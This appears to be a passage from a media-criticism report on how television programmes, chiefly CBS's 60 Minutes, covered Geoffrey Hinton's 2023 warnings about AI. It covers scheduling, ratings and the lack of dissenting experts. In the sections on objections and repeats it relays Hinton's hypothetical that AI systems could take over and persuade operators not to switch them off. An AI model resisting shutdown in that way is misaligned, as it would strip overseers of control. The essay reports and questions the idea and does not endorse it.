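| PBS NewsHour | The White House meeting and his resignation | 4 days | Bennett relayed an objection from unnamed "other experts" |
| Amanpour and Company | His resignation | 8 days | Sreenivasan raised doubts himself |
| CBS, 60 Minutes | No recent event | 160 days | Pelley raised objections himself |

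### Preparation and scheduling

On 2 May Hinton's CNN interview was one of several items in the day's news. At the top of the hour, Tapper mentioned him third, after troops on the Mexican border and a possible default on the national debt, and the interview began more than 40 minutes later. Just before it, Tapper spoke for longer to Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator, about Supreme Court ethics, a colleague's long absence from the Senate and the budget. CNN had about a day to prepare the interview with Hinton, and Tapper ended it by inviting him back because "we have more questions for you".

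A live interview also airs with its mistakes, so viewers heard Tapper's slip about Gebru and the questions Hinton only half answered. The producers of 60 Minutes could cut a failed answer, but viewers couldn't know whether they had also cut an important one.

60 Minutes had no new event to report when it broadcast its segment on Hinton. His resignation was more than five months old, and some of the film was older. CBS's *Public Affairs Broadcasts October 2023* (2023), a list the network filed with the American broadcasting regulator, does not give the date of Pelley's interview with him. It credits the segment's producer, Aaron Weisz, with work on three reports in four weeks: an interview with the attorney general on 1 October, Hinton on 8 October and a report on intelligence chiefs on 22 October. Weisz must have prepared at least some of them at the same time, well before broadcast.

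The edition of 8 October was the first of six that autumn to last 90 minutes. In *'60 Minutes' will air for 90 minutes in the fall*, Bauder (2023) reports that George Cheeks, a senior CBS executive, had asked for the longer editions on some Sundays when the network showed two football games in a row. On those Sundays the programme often started half an hour late. Bill Owens, its executive producer, had to consider whether three extra hours over the season would dilute it. He expected the additional stories to be mostly features and adventures.

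Hinton would probably have got his 13 minutes even if CBS had not had an extra half hour to fill. He was followed by General Mark Milley, who had just stepped down as the most senior American military officer, and then Rich Paul, an agent for basketball players. "The Last Minute", the short item that normally closes the programme, came next, and in it Bill Whitaker asked viewers to stay for a double-length report on 3D-printed houses. That report filled the extra half hour, and the first three segments would have made an ordinary edition without it.

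CBS still put Hinton first, ahead of a general whose story was tied to much more recent news. CBS's *Episode Guide* lists the segment as "Geoffrey Hinton on promise, risks of AI". A week earlier, the network's preview of the edition had featured NASA's plans to print houses on the Moon rather than Hinton.

Hamas attacked Israel on Saturday, 7 October, the day before the broadcast. On Sunday morning the CBS interview programme Face the Nation opened with a report from Tel Aviv and interviewed the Israeli ambassador and the American secretary of state. That evening 60 Minutes, the most popular news programme on American television, began at 7:35 p.m. with Hinton's segment, about a danger that might be years away. CBS's file lists nothing about the attack in that episode. A week later Pelley interviewed President Biden about the war, and Lesley Stahl reported on a family's rescue from a kibbutz.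 A newsmagazine made of finished reports cannot easily be changed in a day, which protected Hinton's segment. A daily programme like Tapper's could have dropped or shortened his interview for bigger news.

### How many people watched

| Programme | Viewers | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, The Lead, 2 May 2023 | No more than 594,000 | CNN's most-watched programme that day |
| PBS NewsHour | 882,000 | Average for 2022 |
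| 60 Minutes, 16 April 2023 | 7.4 million | The edition with Pelley's report on Google |
| 60 Minutes, 17 September 2023 | 11.4 million | Season premiere, after football in most markets |
| 60 Minutes, 8 October 2023 | 9.7 million | The edition with Hinton, after football |
| 60 Minutes, 15 October 2023 | 7.3 million | The edition with Biden, on a Sunday without two football games |

Tapper's programme had at most 594,000 viewers on 2 May, because Anderson Cooper's led CNN that day with that number, according to Mediaite's *Cable News Ratings Wednesday May 3*. CNN averaged 465,000 across the day, and Tapper's audience was probably close to that. He drew 721,000 in the same hour on 3 May, but a shooting in Atlanta had raised CNN's ratings. His usual audience was smaller, because even Cooper's programme, CNN's most popular, averaged only 646,000 that month, according to the trade publication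 Adweek (2023).

The closest audience figure for PBS NewsHour is the 2022 average in the Pew Research Center's *Public Broadcasting Fact Sheet* (Grieco, 2023). The programme had lost about a tenth of its viewers since 2021. The 5 May edition may have drawn more or fewer viewers than the 2022 average, but the difference is unlikely to change the comparison with CBS.

TVLine's *Ratings* gives 60 Minutes an audience of 9.4 million for 8 October, from the preliminary count, and The TV Ratings Guide's *Sunday TV Ratings 10/8/23* (2023) gives 9.68 million after an update. By either figure, it was the most-watched programme of the night apart from sport. The higher figure is at least 16 times Tapper's audience and about 11 times the NewsHour average.

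Football explains part of this. 60 Minutes directly followed CBS's afternoon game, which ran past 7 p.m. and had 23.13 million viewers at the end. The following Sunday, when CBS did not have a second game, Adweek reports that 60 Minutes drew 7.3 million, 2.4 million fewer than the week before, although it had an interview with the president about a new war. Herbert's *CBS, '60 Minutes' again get most weekly television viewership* gives a similar figure for Pelley's double-length report on Google in April. The previous season's average was already close to nine million, so Hinton's name probably did little to raise the audience.

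The 9.68 million is an average over 90 minutes, and Hinton's segment may well have drawn more viewers. It aired while football viewers were still leaving or deciding to stay, and it ended before NBC's evening game, listed for 8:30, which attracted 24.29 million. These figures exclude people who watched excerpts online. CBS told Bauder that the programme's stories got another 15 million views a week on digital platforms, but one person can account for many views.

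### Objections without an opponent

None of the five programmes put Hinton on air with a scientist who disagreed with him. The BBC's written report quoted Bengio, who disagreed with Hinton about the pause letter but shared much of his alarm.

Tapper brought up Gebru and Wozniak, but used neither to challenge the idea that machines might take over. He had been much tougher on Whitehouse a few minutes earlier. He quoted a Republican senator's charge that Democrats were attacking the Supreme Court's legitimacy and a congresswoman's demand that Whitehouse's absent colleague retire, and asked Whitehouse to respond to each. He could have done the same with Hinton by quoting Yann LeCun. Tapper covers Congress every day and knows what each side will say, but in May 2023 he probably did not know the arguments about AI nearly as well.

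In the transcript by Bennett and Cuevas, Bennett relayed the objection that Hinton's warning distracted from present harms. Someone who objects on those grounds may think Hinton is wrong about the future, or may only think other problems should come first. Hinton could answer politely without defending his prediction. Sreenivasan's suggestion that chatbots were only autocomplete was a more fundamental challenge, because if it were right, Hinton would have had much less reason to expect them to outsmart people.

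Pelley's interventions were also more relevant than Tapper's. He objected that people had designed the systems and could turn them off, and both objections address the core of Hinton's case. But once Hinton replied, the segment moved on. A journalist who raises someone else's objection usually has to accept the first plausible answer, whereas a specialist would know what it left out. When Hinton said that the machines would talk people out of switching them off, another computer scientist might have asked for evidence that a system could persuade an operator who expected it to try.

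### One guest or several

There is a good case for giving Hinton the whole segment. His argument has several steps, all of them new to most viewers. Even with 13 minutes, the segment left out the step about sub-goals, and a second scientist would have left Hinton less time. A debate can also mislead. If one expert says machines may take over and another says they will not, viewers may assume the field is evenly split, though two guests cannot show how opinion is divided.

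CBS treated Hinton much as it treated other subjects. Its file names only one interviewee for the report on Milley and only one for the interview with the attorney general a week earlier, on 1 October. The double-length report on the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, broadcast the same day as that interview, relied on a single journalist who had written a book about him. A profile presents a person and their views, and few viewers would take it for a survey of the evidence.

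Hinton mainly made claims about what chatbots understand and what their successors might do, rather than talking about himself. Other scientists could judge those claims as well as he could, whereas an attorney general can explain his own decisions better than anyone else. The segment presented some of Hinton's claims as settled, since nobody contradicted him when he said the systems understood. For nearly ten million people, many of whom had tuned in for football, it may have been the only long explanation of AI they saw that year.

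The other reports that night make the choice look odder. The profile of Rich Paul includes his best friend and two of his clients, one of them LeBron James. The report on 3D printing has nine interviewees, but CBS relied on Hinton alone to explain how humanity might lose control of its machines. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the printing report was twice as long as Hinton's. Many of its interviewees also worked for the company that printed the houses or on its project with NASA, so having more of them did not necessarily bring more disagreement.

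The case for a single guest is strong, but it does not justify leaving out LeCun's disagreement. Pelley could have said in his narration that LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, rejects the idea that machines will dominate people just because they are smarter. That would have taken about nine seconds, around one per cent of the segment, and he could then have asked Hinton why LeCun was wrong. Viewers would still have heard Hinton's argument and learned about his father's beetles, but they would also have known that the argument was in dispute.

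### Repeats, notes and new interviews

The segment was not tied to a news event, so CBS could easily repeat it later. It did so on 16 June 2024, this time placing Hinton second, between a report on a women's federal prison and an interview with the musician and actor Steven Van Zandt. CBS lists earlier broadcasts of both, so the whole edition consisted of repeats. The network had had eight months to consider the criticism of the Hinton segment, but it changed nothing of substance. It still left out LeCun's view, an omission that lack of time might have explained in October but not in June.

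Four months later Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and PBS added an editor's note to the top of its page for the May 2023 interview. Bennett had introduced him to viewers as "one of the leading voices" in AI, and PBS now first tells readers that he shared the prize "for research on artificial intelligence". PBS labelled the note clearly and left the interview unchanged, which is a fair way to update an old page. Still, the prize gives his warning more authority than it had when the interview aired. The Nobel committee honoured his work on how networks learn, which makes him a very good source on that subject but does not show that he is right about what they will do.

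CBS put the October 2023 segment online again as part of a 60 Minutes archive. The description on the CBS News page begins "In 2023" and presents the interview as a record of what Hinton thought then. It calls him a pioneer without mentioning the Nobel Prize, and keeps his statement that there was no guaranteed path to safety.

Hinton returned to CBS Saturday Morning in April 2025. Nolan (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, quotes him as saying that the probability of a takeover was very likely more than 1% and less than 99%. He had joked in similar terms on the programme in March 2023, but this time he also gave an estimate of "sort of 10% to 20%", which he called a "wild guess".

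GZERO World, an international affairs programme on American public television, interviewed Hinton in December 2025. The programme description by GZERO Media (2025) calls him the "Godfather of AI", mentions his Nobel Prize and says that "the godfather has become a whistleblower", without the "sort of" he had used with Tapper. It also says he warns that AI "could wipe out humanity completely". A few lines later it quotes him directly as saying there is "a significant chance they'll take over".
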